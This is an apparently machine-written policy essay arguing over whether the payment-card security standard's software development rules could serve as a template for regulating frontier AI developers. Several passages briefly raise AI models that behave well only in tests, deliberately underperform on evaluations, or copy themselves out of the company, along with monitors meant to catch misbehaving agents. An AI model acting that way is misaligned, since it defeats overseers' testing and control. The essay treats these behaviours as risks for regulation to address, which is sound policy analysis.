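# Payment-card rules for secure software development as a template for regulating frontier AI developers

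## The payment-card standard and the argument for copying it

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the card industry's set of security rules for everyone who handles card data. Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose it by contract rather than by law, through the banks that serve merchants, and outside auditors check many of the companies it covers. A small part of the standard covers software development and requires companies to train their developers, review code before release and guard against named classes of attack. The same approach might work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, since they too build complicated systems whose faults can hurt other people. Whether it would work depends on the details, starting with how a card payment works.

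### Who is who in a card payment

When a cardholder presents a card, the merchant sends a payment request with the card details, often through a processing firm, to its acquirer, the bank that holds the merchant's card-payment account. The acquirer forwards the request over a card brand's network, such as Visa's, to the issuing bank, which gave the cardholder the card. The issuing bank approves or refuses the payment, and its answer returns by the same route in a second or two. If the payment is approved, the merchant receives the money later, minus fees. American Express often fills several of these roles itself.

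Contracts run along the same chain. A corner shop signs with its acquirer, which has signed with the card brand, so the brand can impose its rules on a shop it has never dealt with directly.

The chain also explains why others care about a merchant's security. A thief can copy card numbers from a careless merchant and spend them at a careful one. The issuing bank or the second merchant then bears the loss, while the careless merchant may lose very little. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares payment cards to the electricity grid because in both industries one participant's neglect can compromise everyone else, and both industries wrote their own rules to bring the weakest participants up to a minimum standard.

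Card fraud rose in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB each ran a separate security programme. The programmes had similar aims but different requirements and methods of proving compliance, so a shop that accepted all five brands had to satisfy each one separately. In December 2004 the brands merged their rules into version 1.0 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In September 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC, or the Council) to maintain it.

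### The standard and the Council

The current standard, PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any other whose systems could affect that data's security. Some requirements apply even to a company whose web server controls how a payment form appears but never receives card numbers. A company that outsources its payments still has to make sure the supplier protects the data.

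Some of the rules are exact. Merchants may keep the long card number if they need it and make it unreadable in storage, but they must not keep the short verification code or the PIN once the bank has authorised the payment, even encrypted. An assessor can check compliance with a rule like that by looking for the codes in the merchant's database.

The standard has twelve requirements. A company must (1) install network security controls, (2) configure its systems securely, (3) protect stored card data, (4) encrypt card data sent over public networks, (5) defend against malicious software and (6) develop and maintain secure systems and software. It must also (7) restrict access to those who need it, (8) identify and authenticate users, (9) control physical access, (10) log and monitor activity, (11) test security regularly and (12) support these measures with policies and programmes.

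Each of the twelve main requirements breaks down into detailed requirements, and each of these has a testing procedure that sets out what an assessor should examine, observe or ask. Until 2008 the Council kept requirements and audit procedures in separate documents. Version 1.2 combined them, so a company can read in one place what it must do and how the assessor will check it.

Requirement 6 is the part of PCI DSS that matters for AI developers. It covers fixing known vulnerabilities, controlling changes, and developing bespoke and custom software, which a supplier makes for a company or the company makes for its own use. The rules on training, code review and the list of attacks are all part of the software development section. They are a small share of the standard because most companies under PCI DSS run far more software than they write.

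The Council has separate standards for firms that sell payment software, and one of them, the Secure Software Lifecycle Standard, deals entirely with how a vendor develops its products. A frontier developer resembles such a vendor more than it resembles a shop. PCI DSS only encourages companies that write their own software to treat these standards as good practice. It also warns that a validated product may no longer match the version that passed once a company has customised it, a problem AI developers would recognise, so the assessor has to examine it more closely.

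The Council writes fifteen standards, on subjects from card terminals to card manufacture, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (PCI SSC, 2026). It also qualifies the assessors and lists products and vendors that have passed its programmes. In 2025 it trained 7,539 people. A board of 64 member organisations advises it.

PCI SSC leaves enforcement of the standard to the card brands and acquirers, which decide who must follow it, who must prove compliance, and what the penalties are. Where the standard conflicts with a country's law, the law prevails.

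Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, published in June 2024, is still current. According to PCI SSC's *Just Published*, it corrected and clarified version 4.0 without adding or deleting requirements, so the substance dates from March 2022. The Council has started on a successor. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments* invited feedback on 4.0.1, including ideas about AI, between 3 June and 20 July 2026. No new version had followed by 10 November, when the Council's communications director, Malone (2026), announced its latest guidance in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*. The software standards have moved faster, and Malone reported version 2.0 of the lifecycle standard on 28 September. Still, more than eight years separated versions 3.0 and 4.0 of PCI DSS, which is a very long time in AI.

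### How developers build a frontier model

Programmers write a checkout page line by line, whereas engineers write code that trains a frontier model, and the model's behaviour comes from that training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a very large neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, typically over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but follows instructions badly. Developers then make it more useful through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers, ratings by people or other models, and tasks that a computer can score, such as programming problems. Evaluation means testing what the model can do, including dangerous things like breaking into computers, and what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. The company's staff may then use the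 model to write code and run experiments before any customer has access to it.

Release comes last. A developer can still withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, but not once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

In practice the stages overlap. Developers test during training, resume training after tests and give early versions to staff. This matters for any rule that requires something "before release", because a model with access to its developer's systems can do damage well before release, and an unplanned dangerous ability can appear partway through training.

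Card rules are about security, which means keeping attackers out. The worry about frontier AI is just as much about safety, which means keeping the system from doing harm, with or without an attacker. In card payments the two are nearly the same, because the harm is the theft of card data, which requires an attacker. But an AI developer could guard its weights so well that no intelligence service could copy them, and still sell a model that tells a customer how to make a nerve agent or deletes a client's files while carrying out a task.

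Safety and security depend on each other. A thief who copies a well-behaved model can train the good behaviour out of it, so poor security can undo good safety work. Some cases involve both, such as when a user with a valid account acts as a kind of attacker by tricking a model into doing something it would normally refuse.

### Who has made the comparison

RAND's study is the fullest. Mitch and colleagues examined PCI DSS alongside US regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records and government contractors, and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They focus on security, above all on protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering. They outline four ways of governing it, including an industry-run certification scheme much like the card model, and leave the detailed controls for others to write.

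They treat the older regimes as sources of lessons, including bad ones, and found too little public data on security performance to say which kind of regime works best. Of the options they propose, the closest to Requirement 6 would extend a 2022 US government memorandum on secure software development, rather than the card standard, to developers whose models federal agencies use.

There is very little discussion of this idea beyond RAND's. One commenter under *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards*, an online call for research on how other industries set standards, suggested studying PCI DSS because it works "in an adversarial setting where the threat model isn't super clear". The commenter had no direct experience of compliance and had mostly seen the standard as a reason to pay another company to handle the risky parts.

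The Council's publications on AI are for companies that use it. Malone's *Just Published* introduces a supplement on securing AI in payment systems and defending ordinary systems against AI-aided attacks. Pogorelec's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports the Council's call for a person to approve what AI agents do with cardholder data. None of this governs how anyone trains a model. No one appears to have proposed copying Requirement 6 itself for AI developers.

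American policy proposals have mostly borrowed from industries other than payment cards. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. CEPA's *A High-Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* favours the electricity grid's standards body as a model, with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, as a possible starting point. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants federal minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Three states have already passed laws on such frameworks.

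Most of this is about who should regulate and with what powers. Requirement 6 bears on what exactly a FINRA for AI should require engineers to do, a question it would face from the start.

### The argument in five premises

A safety engineering practice here means any repeatable activity during development that is meant to prevent, find or limit dangerous behaviour or misuse of a system. The argument for regulating such practices with a rule modelled on the payment-card standard is as follows.

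Premise 1: Serious harm often comes from recognisable failings in development.

Premise 2: Known practices reduce those failings.

Premise 3: Following a practice leaves evidence.

Premise 4: An independent party can check that evidence.

Premise 5: Someone can impose consequences on a developer that neglects the practice.

Conclusion: A rule that names the practices, has outsiders check them and penalises neglect would reduce serious harm from frontier AI.

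An injection attack shows how code review, assessment and penalties work together under the payment-card standard. A careless programmer inserts whatever a website's visitor types into a database command, so an attacker can type a command of his own and make the database return card numbers. The mistake and its remedy, which is to keep the visitor's text separate from the command, are both well known, and a competent reviewer will spot the mistake. Reviewers leave comments and approvals in the company's records, an assessor can read them, and the acquirer can penalise a merchant that has no such records.

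Some AI failures would also have an obvious cause and an obvious remedy. Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, trains it for another month and releases it without repeating the tests. The developer should have tested the model again before release, and an outsider can detect the omission by comparing the version recorded in the test logs with the version on sale.

Suppose instead that a model has learned during training to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Its developer may have followed every prescribed practice and kept complete records, so the assessor finds nothing missing, and the harm happens anyway. Premises 3 and 4 hold in this case but don't help, because premises 1 and 2 fail. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "often" in premise 1. A card-style rule would catch much of the serious danger if most of it resembles the untested release,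 but would mainly produce paperwork if most of it comes from models that behave well only in tests.

Premise 2 requires only some evidence that a given AI practice finds mistakes, not proof that an AI system is safe. Another commenter under *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards* objected that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree even about what evidence would be enough. That is a serious problem for a rule that demands proof of safety. A member of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act replied that it need not prevent even such a rule, because if experts can't agree on a method of verification, the standard offers that system no route to compliance (though the Act leaves companies some other routes to market). A rule about practices doesn't require such a method. The card industry requires code review because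 it finds mistakes, though it never proved a payment page secure.

Premise 3 looks the safest, since developers train and test models on computers that can log nearly everything. But a log may show only that a review took place, not whether the reviewer was careful.

The card industry's record gives some reason to doubt premise 4, because companies have suffered breaches after passing their assessments. AI adds problems of access and independence. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an inspection of a frontier model might. It also compares industry funding of the regulator to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

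All five premises rest on the assumption that developers would not do enough on their own. Mitch and colleagues give arguments for and against it. Leading developers have money, expertise, a reputation to protect and, in several cases, published commitments. But they are also racing one another, and former employees have described a lax approach to safety and security. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could favour rich firms over small ones, though this matters less when a rule covers only a handful of very large developers.

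That leaves premise 5. The card brands could impose consequences because merchants need their networks, and they had reason to do so because fraud hurt the banks and merchants on those networks. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who have no contract with anyone in the industry, which is why *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* proposes that outsiders set the standard and that release wait for an independent finding. The US government, at least, has shown that it can stop a model. Lawfare recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified, so developers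 have no list of practices to follow and outside assessors have none to check.

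## Prescribed processes, required outcomes and self-written policies

A health authority that wants to prevent food poisoning in restaurants could order cooks to wash their hands before touching food. It could instead limit the salmonella allowed in the food restaurants sell and let each restaurant decide how to meet that limit. Or it could require each restaurant to write and publish its own hygiene plan, and fine those that break their plans.

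The order to wash hands is a process rule because it prescribes an activity. A cook who skips the activity breaks the rule even if nobody falls ill. The salmonella limit is an outcome rule because it prescribes a result. The restaurant is in breach if its food fails the test, however clean the cooks were. The hygiene plan is a policy rule, which legal scholars call management-based regulation. The restaurant writes the plan on topics chosen by the authority and must then follow it.

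The choice between these kinds of rule depends largely on what the regulator knows and what can be measured. A process rule works only if the regulator knows which activities prevent harm. An outcome rule works without that knowledge, but someone must be able to measure the result, preferably before harm occurs. A policy rule requires neither, which makes it attractive in a field as young as AI safety. However, it is also the easiest to satisfy without achieving anything, because a company can comply fully by following a bad policy.

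### One requirement, two ways to meet it

PCI DSS pairs process rules with outcome rules. Under the defined approach to Requirement 6.2.3, a company reviews its bespoke and custom code before release and corrects what it finds, and the assessor follows the testing procedure listed beside the requirement. PCI SSC also lists a "customized approach objective", the result the review is meant to produce, which is that the software "cannot be exploited via coding vulnerabilities". Under the customized approach, the company may replace the prescribed review with something else if it achieves that result and proves it. The company can choose between the two approaches separately for each requirement, and even for each system.

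The choice between the defined and customized approaches matters most after a break-in. Suppose a company reviewed every change properly, but a thief got in through a mistake the reviewers missed. Under the defined approach, the company did what 6.2.3 requires, and the objective was only guidance. Under the customized approach, it committed to meeting the objective, and the break-in is evidence that it failed.

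Hardly any software could meet the objective of 6.2.3 if it were read literally, since nobody can show that a large program contains no exploitable mistake. The assessor has to decide how much evidence is enough. Some of the other objectives in 6.2 are much easier to work with.

| Requirement | Defined approach: what the company does | Customized approach: what has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1 | Considers security at every stage of development and follows industry standards or best practices | Development follows PCI DSS and secure processes throughout |
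| 6.2.2 | Trains its developers at least once every 12 months | Developers remain knowledgeable and can get help |
| 6.2.3 | Reviews code before release and corrects it | Nobody can exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities |
| 6.2.3.1 | Has someone other than the author do any manual review, and a manager approve it | Nobody can bypass the manual review, and it finds vulnerabilities |
| 6.2.4 | Uses engineering techniques against named classes of attack | Nobody can exploit the software through common attacks |

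The objective of 6.2.1 is barely an outcome, because it more or less repeats the process. The objective of 6.2.3.1 concerns whether the review works, which an assessor could test by planting a few known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. No such test exists for the absolute outcome in 6.2.3, the absence of all mistakes. An AI rule would probably do better to copy the kind of outcome in 6.2.3.1.

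PCI DSS also has a few policy rules. Where a requirement calls for an activity "periodically", the company picks the interval, but it must support the choice with a risk analysis and show that the activity happens often enough to be effective. Similarly, a company must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of their release, but it sets its own timetable for other patches according to the risk. In both cases the company writes part of its own rule, and an assessor can find that part inadequate.

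### The price of the customized approach

A payment company might want to give up code review because it now writes software with a tool that produces mathematical proofs. The tool could prove, for example, that text typed by a visitor never reaches the database as a command. The company may be right that this is better than having a colleague read the code.

To use the customized approach, a company must complete a controls matrix, a table setting out the new control and the evidence for it, and write a targeted risk analysis for that control. Senior management must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the analysis at least every 12 months, according to the requirement's text in Cloudaware's *12.3.2 A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement*. The company itself must then test the control, record what it tested, how, when and with what result, and keep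 collecting evidence that the control still works. It gives all of this material to the assessor.

The assessor must devise a testing procedure because no ready-made one exists. An outside assessor who helped design the control cannot devise its tests or assess it. The company and the assessor must agree that the control fully meets the objective, and in this example they might not. The proof covers only injection attacks, but the objective covers every kind of coding vulnerability, so the assessor would want to know what protects the software from the other kinds.

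PCI SSC aims this approach at "risk-mature" companies, such as those with a risk-management department. A company that assesses itself by questionnaire must bring in a trained assessor to use it, and card brands and acquirers may restrict it further. Some requirements have no customized option, such as the requirement that certain companies check every quarter that staff are following security procedures.

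These documents closely resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. But a safety case has to justify the whole decision. A bad argument for a customized control does less damage because the control replaces only one requirement and the rest of the standard still applies.

### When a company cannot comply

Compensating controls resemble the customized approach but serve a different purpose. A company chooses the customized approach because it prefers another method, whereas it uses a compensating control when it follows the defined approach but can't meet a requirement as written because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint, and must make up for the gap.

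PCI SSC gives the example of a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet released a patch. The company can instead isolate the affected part of the network, let only the necessary devices connect to it and monitor all traffic to it.

The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence and address any extra risk. It must also go beyond what PCI DSS already requires for the same item. For example, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't compensate with long passwords and account lockouts, because PCI DSS already requires both and neither stops someone from reading a password in transit. The assessor reviews every compensating control each year. A company can't use a compensating control to make up for a task it missed in the past, such as one due two quarters ago.

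### The same format for a model release

An AI rule in this format might read as follows.

Before giving outsiders access to a model, the developer must test that exact version for a list of dangerous abilities. It must repeat the tests after any further training.

*Objective:* No outsider has access to a version whose dangerous abilities the developer has not measured.

The objective is modest on purpose. It doesn't promise that the model is harmless, which nobody could prove, only that the developer has looked.

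Suppose a developer trains a finished model for two more days to fix errors in how it formats tables. The defined approach would require the developer to rerun the whole set of tests, which seems wasteful. Under the customized approach, the developer could run a shorter set, provide evidence that this set has detected real changes in the past, and argue that two days of training on table formatting doesn't make a model better at building weapons. The same argument would be much weaker after a month of training on programming problems, since programming and breaking into computers require many of the same skills. An assessor would have to judge whether the argument is sound in each case without a prescribed testing procedure.

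Suppose a developer can't test its model for knowledge of nuclear weapons because the necessary material is classified. That is a real constraint, and a compensating control might be to have cleared government staff run the test. But PCI DSS accepts business constraints as well as technical ones, so an AI rule that copied its text would have to state explicitly that a rival's upcoming launch doesn't count. Otherwise, every developer in a race could document one as a constraint.

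A model that deliberately performs badly on the tests is the hardest case. A developer that ran every test on the right version has met the requirement but arguably failed the objective, because it didn't measure the model's abilities. A rule that states both the requirement and the objective at least makes this gap visible, whereas under a rule that only prescribes the process, the developer would pass.

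### The standard for software vendors

Requirement 6.2 applies only to software made for a company's own use. A shop that buys a checkout program off the shelf has to configure and patch it, but nobody examines the vendor's development practices under 6.2.

An AI rule copied word for word would have the same gap. It would cover a model that a developer builds for its own researchers but not one whose weights it publishes for others to run. It is arguable whether the rule would cover a model that the developer runs on its own servers for paying customers, because the developer is using its own software, much as a payment processor does, but is also clearly selling a product.

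The Council's Secure Software Lifecycle Standard for vendors fits better. Version 1.1 has ten control objectives, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Secure Software Lifecycle Template for Report on Compliance* (2021) sets out:

1. security responsibilities and resources
2. software security policy and strategy
3. threat identification and mitigation
4. vulnerability detection and mitigation
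5. change management
6. software integrity protection
7. sensitive data protection
8. vendor security guidance
9. stakeholder communications
10. software update information

Most of these would need little translation for an AI developer. Change management would cover further training, and integrity protection would cover the weights.

How the standard works is more useful than the list. A vendor's senior leaders must make someone accountable for the security of its products and hear from that person at least once a year. The vendor must write a security policy that covers all ten objectives in enough detail to make its rules and goals measurable. It must also keep an inventory of its assurance processes (the activities it relies on to make its software secure) and evidence that each one works. The assessor then samples those processes and judges whether the evidence reasonably shows that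 they work as intended. An assessor may depart from the stated tests but must explain why and show that the replacement gives at least as much assurance.

This is a policy rule with an outside check on whether the policy works. Suppose an AI developer relies on an automated monitor to catch its AI agents misbehaving. Under such a rule, it would have to state what share of planted misbehaviour the monitor should catch, test the monitor and show the results. The weakness is that the developer sets its own target, so it could comply by promising to catch only one case in ten. The lifecycle standard guards against this by requiring the vendor's strategy to follow methods the industry accepts, but AI developers have far fewer settled methods to follow than payment software vendors do.

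PCI SSC lets an assessor treat all of Requirement 6.2 as met for a company's bespoke or custom software if that software is developed under a process that meets its lifecycle standard. A sister standard, under which assessors examine the software product itself, can stand in only for 6.2.4, the requirement on attacks. Approval of the process therefore satisfies more of Requirement 6.2 than approval of the product does. A full lifecycle assessment is valid for up to 36 months, with a yearly attestation from the vendor in between. A frontier developer could go through several generations of models in that time.

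The PCI Security Standards Council only encourages merchants to choose vendors qualified under its lifecycle standard, and leaves any requirement to the card brands (*Secure Software Lifecycle (Secure SLC)*). Version 1.1 opened the programme to vendors outside payment software (PCI Security Standards Council, 2021). In 2026 the Council asked stakeholders what value companies were getting from their assessments, which suggests it did not already know (*Request for Comments Instructions*, 2026).

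The Council planned to publish version 2.0, the first major revision since the standard appeared in 2019, in the second half of 2026, and Malone reported it in September. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments Draft PCI Secure SLC Standard v2.0* (2026), which accompanied the draft in May, described the requirements as "objective", to give vendors at different levels of maturity the flexibility they need. The Council had also reorganised the text and added material on "digital tools", including AI. It asked reviewers whether the new style of requirement left enough room for vendors that use AI to write software. Only eligible stakeholders who signed a non-disclosure agreement could read the draft. That restriction may be acceptable for payment software, but it would be a poor way to write rules whose failure could hurt people outside the industry.

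### What today's AI rules require

California's SB 53 is a policy rule. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, their review before release or extensive internal use, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

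The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. It also doesn't clearly require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. A large developer must publish a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model, but under that wording it could report that none were involved.

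SB 53's process rules concern disclosure. The developer must review its framework every year, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, issue a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a developer can be penalized up to a million dollars for each violation of its own framework (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

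The New York State Legislature followed California with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers the same ten topics in nearly the same words but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Penalties reach one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. The legislators wrote in the act that developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information, so they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". An earlier draft also required a third-party audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

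The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it doesn't yet bind anyone. It gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). How much detail "in detail" requires may depend on what that office does.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have voluntarily signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Its safety and security chapter combines all the kinds of rule. Signatories write their own framework, as in California, but they must also have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Where the risk calls for it, according to Kodama and Chen, evaluators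 should have enough staff and computing power, enough time (the code recommends at least 20 business days before release), and deep enough access, which may include a version of the model with minimal safeguards.

The code's security requirement is close to an outcome rule. Each signatory sets a goal that specifies which kinds of attacker it will protect its models from. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders, and the code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. An appendix lists security measures, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same objectives, which is effectively the customized approach.

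The AI Act treats the whole code in a similar way. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures meet the act, for instance by comparing them one by one with the code's measures. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access. As with PCI DSS, a company that chooses its own methods has more paperwork. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

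SP 800-218A, which the US standards agency NIST published in July 2024, comes closest to Requirement 6 in subject. It extends NIST's general guidance on secure software development to AI. NIST recommends that developers protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, check data for signs of poisoning (examples that an attacker has planted to corrupt the model) before training on it, track where the data came from, and include models in their security testing. A process rule could require these engineering practices, but nobody has to follow them now. They also deal mainly with attackers, and much less with models that cause harm without an attacker's involvement.

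A large buyer can turn guidance into a rule. The US government did this in a 2022 memorandum, when it told agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following the practices in NIST's general guidance. Mitch and colleagues suggest extending that memorandum to AI developers.

| Text | Kind of rule | Engineering practices it prescribes | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Policy rule, plus prescribed disclosures | None; the developer describes its own | Law in force |
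| RAISE Act (New York) | Policy rule, plus prescribed disclosures | None; the developer describes its own in detail | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Mixture of all three | Independent evaluation of new models; proper resources for evaluators; security against named kinds of attacker | Voluntary way to comply with a binding act |
| SP 800-218A (NIST) | Process recommendations | Protecting weights and data, checking data, testing models | Voluntary |

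The two state laws make developers explain what they do and punish them for failing to do what they say, but do not require any particular safety engineering practice. An American rule modelled on Requirement 6 would add that requirement.

### The case for prescription and the case against

Prescribed processes give people specific steps to follow. PCI SSC recommends the defined approach to companies that want more direction. An engineer knows what to do when told to "test the final version for these eight abilities", but not when told to "manage catastrophic risk".

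Prescription should also make companies easier to compare. If two developers run the same test on their models, an outsider can compare the results, whereas frameworks written by different legal departments may not use the same thresholds. This advantage is limited because the results of a test for hacking ability depend on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, and a developer that wants a low score can make little effort. The EU code's provisions on evaluators' time, access and resources are a sensible response, though they make the prescription much longer.

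Rules that hold developers to their own policies can discourage precise commitments, a problem that seems to merit more attention than it gets. Under SB 53 a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment but not for declining to make one, so a company with precise commitments runs a greater legal risk than one with vague commitments. Defenders of the law can answer that journalists, customers and rival companies will notice a weak published framework, and that a developer has to justify any material change in public. New York's "in detail" requirement should also help. But a developer may still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a reason. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, whereas PCI DSS sets a one-month limit for critical patches.

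The usual complaint against prescribed processes is that they lead to box-ticking, where a company does what the assessor will check and gives it no further thought. A manager can approve a hundred code reviews in an afternoon, and an AI developer could run the required tests on the required version and file the results unread. An outcome rule offers some protection against the theft of card numbers, because the company pays when the theft comes to light. It offers much less against the release of a pathogen, because a penalty afterwards would do little good.

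An outcome rule also requires some prescription. To check an objective such as "the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon", the regulator must specify which novices, which weapon, how many days of trying and how much improvement over a search engine counts as help, which amounts to writing a testing process. The better defence against box-ticking is probably to require evidence that a developer's process works, as the lifecycle standard does.

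Obsolescence is the more serious objection for AI. A change to PCI DSS can take years to come into force. Companies used to be able to protect their public web applications either by having specialists review them at least once a year and after significant changes, or by installing an automated system to detect and block attacks. PCI SSC made the automated system compulsory in version 4.0, published in March 2022, but the change took effect only after 31 March 2025. Three years' notice gives merchants time to prepare, but an AI developer given the same notice of a new test could release several models before the test became compulsory.

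A drafter can reduce the problem by fixing only the duties that age slowly. "Test the version you release" will probably make sense for as long as developers release models, while the list of tests could sit in an annex that a committee revises every few months. Requirement 6.2.1 instead requires development in line with industry standards or best practices, without saying what they are. That wording never goes out of date, but it loses much of the clarity that was the reason for prescribing a process. In AI, it would also let a handful of companies define best practice as what they already do.

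Prescribed processes can allow some flexibility in timing. A company that misses a quarterly task under PCI DSS can still meet the requirement if it already had a process that alerted it promptly, identified the cause, got the task done and documented all this. A company that simply forgot has not met the requirement.

The customized approach is the card industry's main answer to both complaints, but it is particularly risky in AI. PCI DSS covers so many companies that the defined approach remains the norm even if some large ones customize. There are only a few frontier developers, and all of them have the money and staff to produce a controls matrix. If each one customized every requirement, there would be no common standard for comparing them. PCI SSC allows no customized option for some requirements. An AI rule could do the same for the duty to test each released version, while leaving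 developers free to argue for better tests.

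## Training requirements for the people who build the system

Under Requirement 6.2.2, a company must train the developers of its bespoke and custom software at least once every 12 months. The training must cover software security relevant to each person's job and programming languages, including secure design and secure coding. If the developers use security testing tools, the training must also cover how to find vulnerabilities with them.

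The training has to fit the programming language because different languages allow different mistakes. A C programmer can accidentally write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite whatever is stored after it. Java prevents this automatically, so a lesson on it would waste a Java team's time.

PCI SSC leaves most other decisions to the company, which may run the course itself or hire someone to teach it. The guidance recommends teaching programmers how to stop old vulnerabilities from returning, and updating the course as accepted practice changes. But the requirement doesn't specify minimum hours or call for an exam. It also doesn't expressly make a new programmer take the course before writing any code.

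Under testing procedure 6.2.2.a, the assessor reads the company's written development procedures to check that they provide for training with all the required elements. Under 6.2.2.b, the assessor examines training records and interviews programmers to check that they received this training and that it suited their jobs and programming languages. The interviews might expose a company that invented its records, but they may miss a programmer who attended and learned nothing, because the assessor only has to verify that the training took place.

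### Attendance, competence and licences

A rule can require people to attend a course or to prove their competence, for example by finding planted mistakes in a page of code. It can also require them to hold a professional licence, as doctors must, which an outside body grants and can withdraw.

The defined approach to 6.2.2 requires only that programmers attend training, so a company that follows it never has to measure what they know. The customized approach objective is that programmers "remain knowledgeable" about secure development and about attacks on the languages they use, and can get help when they need it, which is closer to requiring competence.

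Programmers may know little about secure coding. In 2013 Denim Group, a professional services firm, gave about 600 programmers a 15-question quiz on the subject. The average score was 59%, and those with more than seven years of experience did no better, according to Dark Reading's *Study* (2013). Most of those tested had received less than three days of security training, so the results are weak evidence of what a good course achieves. The quiz does show that competence is easy to measure, and an assessor could check test scores as easily as an attendance list.

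A quiz can't show whether people use what they know. *Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) cites research in which programmers who had to store passwords did not apply their security knowledge unless someone asked them to. A better test would be to give programmers an ordinary task, without mentioning security, and check whether their code is secure.

A licence would give engineers a personal reason to refuse an unsafe order, since they could lose the right to practise. But licensing requires an examining body and broad agreement on what a competent practitioner knows. AI safety has no such body, and the agreement is partial at best. For now, requiring tested competence seems more realistic.

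### Does security training reduce vulnerabilities?

There is little evidence on whether secure-coding training makes code more secure. Ryan and colleagues found no earlier study that focused mainly on this question. Some studies with other aims touched on it, with conflicting results. In one laboratory study, programmers who had taken security classes did better according to the text, but a table gave a correlation of −0.313, which would mean they did somewhat worse. Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell which was right.

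The largest body of data comes from programming contests in 2015 and 2016. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker et al., 2019) analysed 130 teams that each built a program, such as cash-machine software, which other teams then attacked. Many contestants had just completed online courses in software security and cryptography. Taking these courses did not help predict whether a team's program would have a security bug, so the final statistical model excluded this factor.

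Programming language mattered far more. The odds of a security bug were about 11 times higher for programs in C or C++ than in languages such as Java, with a plausible range of about 2 to 50. This suggests that safer tools can prevent more security bugs than better-informed developers can.

The contests don't prove that training is useless. Nobody assigned the courses at random, and in one of the three contests every team had taken them, which left few untrained teams for comparison. Ryan and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of the contest data found a large benefit that narrowly missed statistical significance. Contestants who hadn't taken these courses may have studied security elsewhere.

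The most direct test is *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 programmers used an AI model to build user-account management software, once before training and once after. The training covered where in a system each kind of protection belongs and provided a structure for stating security constraints in instructions to the model.

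| Weaknesses in the 12 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 162 | 111 |
| Critical | 24 | 5 |
| Permissions and access to data | 30 | 14 |
| Availability and resistance to abuse | 13 | 15 |

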